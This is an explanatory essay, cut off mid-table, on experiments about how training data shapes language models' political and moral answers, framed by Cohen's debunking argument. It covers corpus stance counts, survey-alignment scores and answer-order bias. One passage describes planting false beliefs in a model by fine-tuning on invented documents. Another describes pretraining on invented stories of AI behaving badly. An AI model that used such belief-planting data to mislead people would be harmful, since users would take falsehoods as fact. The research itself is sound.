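# Experiments showing how pretraining and fine-tuning data shift models' political and moral outputs

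## What a model trained on different text would say, and why it matters

A large language model learns to generate text by training on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people and full of opinions. When a user asks whether a country should admit more migrants, or whether a kind lie is wrong, the model's answer depends partly on what that writing contained. Researchers have tested this by changing the text, training models on it and recording how their political and moral answers change. The results bear on the old question of how much confidence a person's view deserves if they would have held the opposite view after growing up or studying somewhere else.

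In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls that in 1961 he could do graduate work at either Harvard or Oxford, and chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers then attached great importance to the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of the meanings of words alone (bachelors are unmarried), and synthetic truths, which depend on something more. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, had argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided that they failed. Philosophers of the same generation who had studied at Harvard mostly sided with Quine, and Cohen could not believe that this was a coincidence.

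Cohen had reasons for his view, but it disturbed him that the Harvard graduates had reasons too, and that he could point to nothing, apart from where he had studied, that made his better than theirs. By contrast, someone whose parents taught that the earth is round might have believed it flat if raised by other parents, but can still say that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. Political convictions seemed to Cohen more like the Oxford case. He grew up in a communist home, and he admitted that it would shake his egalitarianism to meet an identical twin who had been raised in a middle-of-the-road household and was comfortable with limited inequality.

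### The bare argument

Oxford is an irrelevant influence in this story. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines one as a factor that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her opinions about gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it is relevant to any belief about where she was born. A cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen.

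An argument that a belief loses support because of how it was caused is a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces the form to a causal premise (some process explains why the person believes a claim) and an epistemic premise (that process does not track the truth), from which it follows that the belief is unjustified. Forming a belief by tossing a coin is the plainest instance. The conclusion is a limited one. Even a successful debunking argument leaves open whether the claim is true, and it gives nobody a reason to believe the opposite. Applied to upbringing and education, the argument runs:

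1. A person believes a claim, and would have believed a rival claim after a different upbringing or education.
2. The difference between the two upbringings has no bearing on which claim is true.
3. So the person's belief has less support than it seemed to have.

Cohen's own version adds the principle that people lack good reason to believe a claim over its rival if they cannot justifiably think their grounds are better than the other side's. He was not sure the argument was sound, but he thought its premises were hard to fault and its conclusion hard to accept.

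For a language model, the place of the upbringing goes to the corpus, the body of text on which developers train it:

1. Trained on another corpus, the model would have answered the question differently.
2. The difference between the two corpora has no bearing on which answer is true.
3. So the model's answer lends little support to the claim it contains.

The conclusion is slightly different for models. Cohen wanted to know whether he could rationally go on believing something, while the version for models is about how far a reader should rely on an answer. It would apply even to a model that had no beliefs, just as a reader can doubt a thermometer's accuracy.

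Experiments can test only the first premise. Researchers can swap one newspaper archive for another and count the answers that change, but that count can't settle whether the difference between the archives bears on the truth. If one archive reports a famine accurately and the other omits it, answers about the famine will differ for a good reason. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* makes the same distinction for studies of human judgment, and labels the premise that some factor substantially influenced a judgment "empirical". Philosophers also dispute whether the conclusion follows even if both premises are true.

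### Where text enters during training

Developers train a model in stages, each on a different kind of text. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable in future. The adjustment works the same way whether the text is a report, a slogan or a lie. If most passages in a corpus that begin "taxes on the rich are" continue with "too low", then "too low" becomes the likely continuation.

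Most of what follows pretraining is hard to observe in commercial models because their developers don't publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage for one family of models. The table lists these stages in order. The sizes of the two fine-tuning datasets come from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the same models.

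| Stage | Text that enters | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers and other general sources | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text on code, mathematics and general knowledge, with some instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | A mix that draws on long documents, many of them scientific | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model |
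| Supervised fine-tuning | Example prompts with the desired responses | 3 gigabytes |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other | 810 megabytes |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, mainly in mathematics and coding; the model writes the responses and receives a score | Small beside pretraining |

The first three stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. The last three, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Ceron and colleagues list 4.05 terabytes of pretraining data, more than a thousand times the size of the supervised fine-tuning set. But size alone does not determine influence, because the small datasets come late and consist of examples of how to respond to a person, which is the behaviour a political questionnaire measures. An experimenter can change the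 text at any stage, but should not expect the same result from each.

### Four research designs

The first premise concerns a counterfactual corpus, a body of text that the model could have trained on instead of the actual one. *MAGIC* (2025) poses the general problem of predicting how a model would behave if its developers had trained it on a different dataset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the direct way to find out is to change the dataset, retrain the model and look at its outputs. Both papers develop methods for estimating the result without retraining. Most research on political and moral answers uses neither approach, and its designs differ in how closely they resemble direct retraining.

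The easiest method is to compare the content of the existing training data with the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three model families, classified documents as supporting or opposing positions on eight policy issues, and checked whether the models leaned the same way on each issue. If models absorb the opinions in their training data, the two should correlate. They would also correlate if something else pushed both in the same direction. For instance, the people who write fine-tuning examples may share the majority opinions of the people who write web pages. A correlation across issues within one corpus also cannot show how the same model would have answered if it had been trained on another corpus.

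A second design compares a model's answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) used public opinion poll questions to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. This design shows which groups a model resembles, and it lets researchers measure the gap between a model and the public against the gap between Democrats and Republicans. It does not show why a model resembles a particular group. A model might resemble young graduates because they wrote much of its corpus, or because a company's raters preferred the kind of answers young graduates give.

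To establish that training text causes a model to answer as it does, researchers have to change the text. One way is continued pretraining, which gives an existing model more next-token training on text the researchers choose. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) is an early study of how political leanings in pretraining data affect those of models. More recently, in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama 2 further on news scripted by the Chinese government. If two copies of a model differ only in the added text, that text explains any difference in their answers. But the model sees the added text in concentrated form after learning from everything else, whereas in an ordinary corpus the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. Waight and colleagues call the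 method an imperfect approximation of the ideal experiment, which would alter the training data of a large model itself. They could not run that experiment because companies do not disclose their training procedures and training many models from scratch costs too much.

A few teams have pretrained models on different text at a smaller scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of text about AI by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. Each run took roughly 20,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. One model learned from an ordinary corpus and another from a corpus without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other. All four then went through identical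 post-training. No design comes closer to the first premise, because the altered text is there from the beginning or close to it. The remaining gap is scale, since the largest commercial models are much bigger and have more extensive post-training.

### What a control corpus is for

Both kinds of intervention need a comparison, and the choice of comparison determines what the result means. Suppose a team wants to know whether training on a newspaper that favours restricting immigration would shift a model's answers. At first, 40 percent of the model's answers to a set of migration questions favour tighter limits. After the team continues pretraining on 50,000 of the newspaper's articles, the figure rises to 58 percent, so the articles seem to have added 18 points.

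But the model's answers might also have moved because it trained on 50,000 extra documents, or because it trained on much more text about migration. To separate these effects, the team trains two fresh copies of the original model. The first trains on 50,000 random web pages and ends at 43 percent. The second trains on 50,000 news agency reports covering the same topics in the same months, and ends at 52 percent. On these invented figures, further training alone accounts for 3 of the 18 points, news about migration for another 9, and the newspaper's editorial line for the remaining 6.

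A good control corpus matches the text under study in everything except the feature whose effect the team wants to isolate. Waight and colleagues used two such controls: Chinese state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched by topic and date, and a random sample of Chinese web text. Tice and colleagues had to control for corpus size, because they removed documents. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and they replaced it by repeating documents from the remainder, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of data.

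No control is completely neutral. The 6 points in the example measure the distance between one newspaper and one agency, and an agency with a permissive slant would have made that distance larger. Controls still help test the second premise of the debunking argument as well as the first. If most of a shift also appears with plain agency reports, part of it may come from facts about migration that were missing from the model's earlier training data, and a difference in facts is much harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a difference in editorial line.

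### Outputs and beliefs

The first premise is about models' answers, which researchers record in several ways. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software usually draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In the experiments, an output may be a single written response, the option a model picks from a fixed list, or a rate or average over many trials. Tice and colleagues report how often a model chose the worse of two actions, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question. Waight and colleagues report how often the further-trained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ceron and colleagues score a model's stance, which they define as how consistently it supports or opposes a policy, from -1 to 1. Scores on one of these measures cannot be compared with scores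 on another, and some of the measures are unreliable.

A changed answer does not necessarily mean a changed belief, and whether models have beliefs at all is an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent with the model's other such states, uniform across topics, and used when the model produces text. They allow that current models may have no states that qualify.

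In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit (the true figure is 350). They then tested whether the model used the claim in loosely related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. When the prompt merely stated the falsehood, the model used it readily but often abandoned it in debate. After training on tens of thousands of invented documents, the model usually maintained the falsehood, both in debate and when told to reason from first principles. Even then, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

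Political and moral answers are harder to examine in this way. Slocum and colleagues knew the right baking temperature and could compare the model's internal activity with its activity for other settled facts, but there are no agreed answers on abortion or redistribution. The other two tests still apply. An experimenter can check whether a model that has come to favour lower taxes on a questionnaire also favours them when drafting a budget, and whether it still does after the experimenter objects a few times. If the model passes the first check and fails the second, it has given two different answers to the same question, and the claim that it "would have answered differently" after other training holds only for some ways of asking.

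## Political content of open training corpora compared with model stances

Ceron and colleagues compared training text with model stances in Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose corpora have no datasets in common. Falcon 2 was trained mainly on RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl, and Pythia on the Pile, an older collection.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from five datasets and used all of a sixth, the much smaller preference-optimization set. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, which left between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per dataset. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions defined left and right in American terms. For example, "estate tax" was a sign of left-leaning text and "death tax" a sign of right-leaning text.

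| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

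On average, 5.4 percent of the documents in the first four datasets have a political leaning, compared with 2.46 percent in the two post-training sets. The share of left-leaning documents is lower in the post-training data, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher because right-leaning text almost disappears.

Ceron and colleagues checked the judges against two sets of human-labelled documents. The judges identified 59 percent of the left-leaning news articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. For web documents, the figures were 81 and 89 percent. Because the judges missed a larger share of left-leaning documents, the true left-to-right ratios may be somewhat higher than the measured ones.

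Mistakes about neutral text are harder to assess. The judges wrongly gave a political leaning to 14 percent of the neutral news articles, and the web test contained no neutral documents. Most neutral text in the corpora is material such as casual chat and programming help, which is difficult to mistake for politics, but there is so much of it that even rare mistakes add up. If the judges mislabelled 1 percent of the neutral documents in Dolma 3, those would make up about a sixth of everything they flagged as political. Even if all of those documents had been labelled left-leaning, the corrected ratio would still be about 1.3, so the direction of the skew is more certain than its size.

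The 2025 version of the paper, which covered the older Olmo 2, also traced the documents' sources. Left-leaning text came mainly from The Guardian and HuffPost, while right-leaning text came from more scattered and more partisan sites, such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. Both sides often wrote about the same topics. On climate, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and doubts about rapid regulation. That disagreement is partly about values and partly about what climate science has established, so a corpus's lean may affect whether a model trained on it gives true answers.

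### Scoring documents and models on eight issues

A left or right label is too coarse to compare with a model's answers. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. A corpus's score on a policy is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the Pile, 971 documents support an expanded welfare state and 447 oppose it, which gives (971 − 447) / (971 + 447) = 0.37. The same calculation on their other counts for the Pile and RefinedWeb gives these scores:

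| Policy | Pile: support | Pile: oppose | Pile: score | RefinedWeb: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 971 | 447 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
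| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 | −0.41 |

Some of these scores are uncertain. On average, 78 percent of the judge's "support" and "oppose" labels were correct, and it found 84 percent of the stances that human annotators had marked. It did worst on law and order, where 31 percent of its labels were wrong. At that rate, about 840 of the Pile's 2,708 labels on the topic would be wrong, roughly twice the margin between the two sides, so even the sign of that score could be wrong. Results also differ somewhat between studies. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), an analysis of the web corpus C4, found strong progressive leanings on subjects such as abortion and gender equality but a rough balance on economic topics, whereas the Pile and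 RefinedWeb both score well below zero on free markets.

Ceron and colleagues scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are online questionnaires that match voters to parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it moves a model's score towards support for the welfare state. They presented each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, and with 12 different instructions, for a total of 72 versions. The models answered every version 30 times, or 2,160 times per statement. A model's score on a policy is its average over that policy's statements.

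A score near zero in a corpus means that supporters and opponents are about equally numerous, but in a model it can also mean that the answers flip with the wording. Even consistent answers to a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and had nine of them vote on 48 real referenda. The questionnaire answers did not predict the votes. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones.

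### What eight data points can support

Ceron and colleagues compared corpus and model scores with a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.88. Falcon 2 correlated with RefinedWeb at 0.88, but Pythia correlated with the Pile at only 0.66, which was not statistically significant. For the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the 2025 version gives 0.88 for the base model and 0.93 after preference optimization.

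Each of these correlations is calculated from eight points, one per policy. With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.88, and of slightly below zero to 0.93 for 0.66.

The eight policies are also not independent, because people and parties tend to hold these positions in bundles. If a candidate fully supported the first four policies in the table and fully opposed the last four, a familiar left-liberal platform, their answers would correlate with the Pile's scores at 0.90. A high correlation between a model and the corpus may therefore reflect little more than a shared left lean, which the model could have acquired in several ways.

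Pythia has no post-trained version, and its low figure may partly reflect how base models answer questionnaires. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites work by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied so much with the phrasing that surveys could not measure their leanings. Such noise weakens a correlation even where a real relationship exists.

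Lerner and Yvon measured how much probability ten models (five base models and their post-trained versions) gave to texts by political parties, rather than using questionnaires. Across datasets covering 37 languages, the models were worse at predicting the words of far-right and nationalist parties than those of social democrats. In Portuguese, for instance, Socialist Party texts were among the easiest to predict and those of the far-right party Chega among the hardest. For parties in the European Parliament, prediction difficulty had a correlation of 0.99 between base and post-trained models, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that the difference between parties comes from pretraining. But an unusual style can also make a text hard to predict, whatever the model's stance, and it would affect both versions of a model and so raise the correlation.

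Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, reached the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They tested seven base models and their chat versions, and traced the bias to post-training. Both findings could be right, since favouring one country over another is different from favouring welfare spending. But together they make it risky to assume that a finished model's leaning came from its pretraining corpus.

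### Comparing a model with a corpus it never saw

If a model takes its stances from its own corpus, its stances should match that corpus better than others. This is hard to check because the corpora are so similar. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997 across the eight policies, and the average correlation over all pairs of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets is 0.96.

Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.90 with corpus A, and corpus A correlates at 0.96 with corpus B, which the model never saw. Call these two correlations a and b. The essay *when is correlation transitive* gives the lowest value that the correlation between the model and corpus B can take:

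ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The lower limit here is 0.864 − √(0.19 × 0.0784), or 0.74, so the model's correlation with the unseen corpus must be at least 0.74, which would itself be significant with eight points. The upper limit, with a plus sign instead of the minus, is 0.99, so the model could correlate more strongly with the unseen corpus than with its own.

Ceron and colleagues do not report how well any model matches another family's corpus, but their figures allow a narrow estimate in one case. Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, and RefinedWeb correlates with the Pile at 0.997, so Falcon 2 must correlate with the Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91. Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, correlates with it at only 0.66. The Pile's political content therefore matches Falcon 2's stances more closely than Pythia's.

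This likeness between corpora is specific to politics. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to identify which dataset a passage came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are all filtered versions of the same public web archive, Common Crawl. The classifier still identified the right one 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. On the simpler task of telling C4 from FineWeb, it reached 88 percent, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 percent. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter each explain some of its success.

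Mansour and Heckel then applied the classifier to text written by models trained on different corpora, and it could identify which corpus each model had learned from. Models therefore pick up features peculiar to their own training data. The political comparison lacks a test of this kind, so whether models also pick up small political differences remains an open question. Existing measurements could help answer it, because the Pile and Dolma 3 differ significantly in the strength of their stance on five of the eight policies. Researchers could check whether Pythia and Olmo 3 differ in the same direction on those five.

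The 2025 version of Ceron and colleagues' paper presented the correlations as compelling evidence that training data strongly shapes models' political behaviour. The 2026 revision describes the findings as associative, not causal, which seems right. The similarity of the corpora also complicates the first premise of the debunking argument, that a model would have answered differently if trained on another corpus. If Pythia's developers had used RefinedWeb instead of the Pile, the model would have learned from a nearly identical balance of opinion on all eight policies. Its answers might have stayed the same even if they depended entirely on the text. For the premise to hold, the other corpus would probably have to differ politically far more than these two do.

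## Survey comparisons between models and demographic groups

Demographic groups differ more sharply in their politics than RefinedWeb and the Pile do, and pollsters have already recorded these groups' opinions on thousands of questions. Santurkar and colleagues built a test for language models from those polls, and their method became standard.

### From poll answers to an alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls that the American pollster Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, gender, privacy and economic inequality. Pew records respondents' age, income, education, race, religion, party and other traits, so researchers can calculate how each of 60 groups answered.

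The model receives a question with a lettered list of answers. The researchers take the probability it gives each letter as the next token, drop the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 100 percent. They then compare each answer's probability with the percentage of a demographic group that chose it.

One question asks how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality. Suppose a model and a group answered as follows (the percentages are invented):

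| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting that turns one row into the other, where moving probability by one option costs one unit. Here, 30 points move from the first answer to the second, 20 from the second to the third, and 10 from the third to the fourth, so the distance is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. With N ordered options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, and the alignment score is

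1 − distance / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.60 / 3 = 0.80

A score of 1 means the model's percentages for each answer match the group's, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores on all the questions. The measure takes the order of the answers into account, so if everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that gave 100% probability to "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that gave 100% to "not at all" would score 0.

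### Which groups the first models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Each of the 60 demographic groups matched the opinions of the American public as a whole better than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The table gives scores for two OpenAI models of the same size. Davinci is a base model, while text-davinci-003 also had post-training on human feedback.

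| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Republicans | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Democrats | 0.781 | 0.718 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people, although AI21's only model of this kind behaved much like the base models. Human feedback may not explain the whole difference in the table, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model.

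Text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci with every group in the table, partly because it usually gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single answer. It approved of President Joe Biden with over 99 percent probability, whereas some Democrats disapproved of him. The model matched the most common answer among liberals and moderates but not the spread of opinion within either group. It aligned with conservatives on religion, so its liberal lean did not extend to every topic.

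Santurkar and colleagues identified people aged 65 and over and widowed people as groups that all the models reflected poorly. For davinci, the oldest group's score is 0.025 below the youngest group's. For text-davinci-003 the gap is only 0.002, so the model reflects the oldest group poorly but not much worse than other ages.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only slightly closer to the group's. The researchers tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, giving the group's identity as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question, they kept whichever of the three prompts matched the group best, which raises the models' scores. Most scores rose by a similar, modest amount for every group, and none of the disparities between groups disappeared.

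### The objection from answer order

These scores depend on a model's probabilities for the letters A to D, and those probabilities may have little to do with opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey about topics such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women.

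To cancel this bias, the researchers averaged the results over many different answer orders. The base models then spread their probability almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Most Americans answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but the models split almost evenly on that question too.

Evenly spread answers make the alignment score misleading. In the invented example above, a model that gave each answer 25 percent would score 0.83 with the group, better than the 0.80 of the model with a definite view. With a second group that split 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent, the same model would score only 0.63. It would seem to side with the first group even though it had no view about corporations.

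In the Pew polls, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups the base models had seemed to represent well gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories. These were the poorest among income groups, moderates among ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. People aged 65 and over and the widowed, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, gave the least even answers in their categories.

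Santurkar and colleagues had already checked for order effects by repeating their analysis with the answer options shuffled. Scores fell slightly, but the tuned model, text-davinci-003, still aligned better with Democrats (0.703) than with Republicans (0.656). The base model, davinci, lost its small Democratic lean, scoring 0.784 with Democrats and 0.787 with Republicans.

Shuffling also doesn't address the part of the objection about evenly divided groups. But evenness alone doesn't easily explain why davinci scored higher with poor people and text-davinci-003 with rich people, a reversal that persisted after shuffling. However, Santurkar and colleagues used only one random order per question, and when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many, most of the differences between models disappeared.

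A better approach is to remove the lettered options from survey questions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 Pew questions on economics in free text, as if in an interview, and used a model judge to assign each response to an answer category. They compared three base models, one from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3, with their post-trained versions. On average, the base models' answers were closer to the human percentages than an even spread across the categories would be. The base models also reproduced some of the pattern of disagreement among six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The distances between groups in the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real distances. This suggests that the base models contain information about what different groups think, even if lettered options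 are a poor way to extract it.

### Replications on newer models

The free-text experiment also confirms the early contrast between base and post-trained models, this time with matched pairs. When the results are converted to the alignment score used for OpinionQA, the base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study average 0.85 to 0.86 and the post-trained models 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.81 for an even spread of answers. When playing members of different groups, base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

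This uniformity within groups persists in some of the latest models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-6-sol with descriptions of many invented Americans. On three of five Pew questions, 97 to 100 percent of these simulated people gave the same answer. Demographic prompts can also have too little effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved one model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error.

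Models predict a group's survey answers much better when asked to estimate percentages than when asked to answer as its members. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, on 382 real differences between groups in recent opinion surveys. The models got the direction right in 79 to 83 percent of cases, with half credit where they predicted no difference. A conventional statistical model based on demographics scored 77 percent. Current models can evidently describe many groups whose answers they do not give by default.

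The default answers favour different groups on different tasks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the labels that open models and human annotators assign to text. Every instruction-tuned model was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closer to college-educated annotators than to others. Most of these models were closest to the youngest annotators, but base models were generally closest to the oldest, the reverse of davinci's ranking on the polls.

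*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile more closely than in Myanmar and Egypt. Prompting in a country's own language improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. Gaps also appear within countries. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 accurately reproduced the views of American Democrats and liberals on abortion, but did badly with the views of poorer and less educated Chinese respondents on capitalism.

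Older measurement problems persist. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average responses by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model answering as liberals, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.26. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranks 66 countries and regions by their alignment with an Olmo 3.1 model. Mongolia comes second, even though Mongolian text is scarce and the model learned mostly from English. Mongolians' survey answers happen to be almost evenly spread, which may explain the high ranking.

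### Supreme Court cases: closer to respondents or to documents?

Studies usually compare models with either survey responses or training corpora. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on contentious subjects such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 Americans had told pollsters whether they agreed with each decision. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 77 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with 29 percent of Democrats.

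For each case, Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for relevant documents. A search for terms such as "lethal injection" and "capital punishment" found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus of the first OLMo models. Llama-3-70B scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it), and the researchers used the average as the corpus's level of support. Eight models then answered every question 30 times. Xu and colleagues correlated each model's support across the 32 cases with the support in the corpora and among the survey respondents.

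Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models had no significant correlation with the public, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o and both OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with the human groups, according to the Williams test, which compares two correlations that involve the same model. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the nearest public stand-in for its own corpus, and at 0.48 with Democrats, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

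With 32 cases, the correlation of 0.63 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.80, which is narrower than it would be with eight policy issues. But the study has the same problem as the corpus-wide stance measurements, because six of the eight models' answers correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, whether or not the models had trained on them. The results therefore show only that several models' answers resemble web documents more than poll responses. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners probably write much of the text about court cases in any large web corpus, and their opinions could differ from those of ordinary poll respondents.

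The choice of cases also affects how partisan a model appears. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 32 models with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

### Training a model on a group's survey answers

If prompting does little to reproduce a group's opinions, researchers can train a model on the opinions directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, created a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training portion has 3,229 Pew questions that do not come from the OpinionQA polls, with the answers of 22 American groups. The model receives a group and a question, and training adjusts its probabilities for the lettered answers towards the group's percentages.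 The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(a) · ln [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the answers. If 40 percent of a group chose an answer to which the model gives 5 percent, that answer adds 0.83 to the total. At 35 percent it adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes hardest against neglecting answers that many people gave.

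Suh and colleagues then measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers on OpinionQA:

| Model | Best prompting result | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
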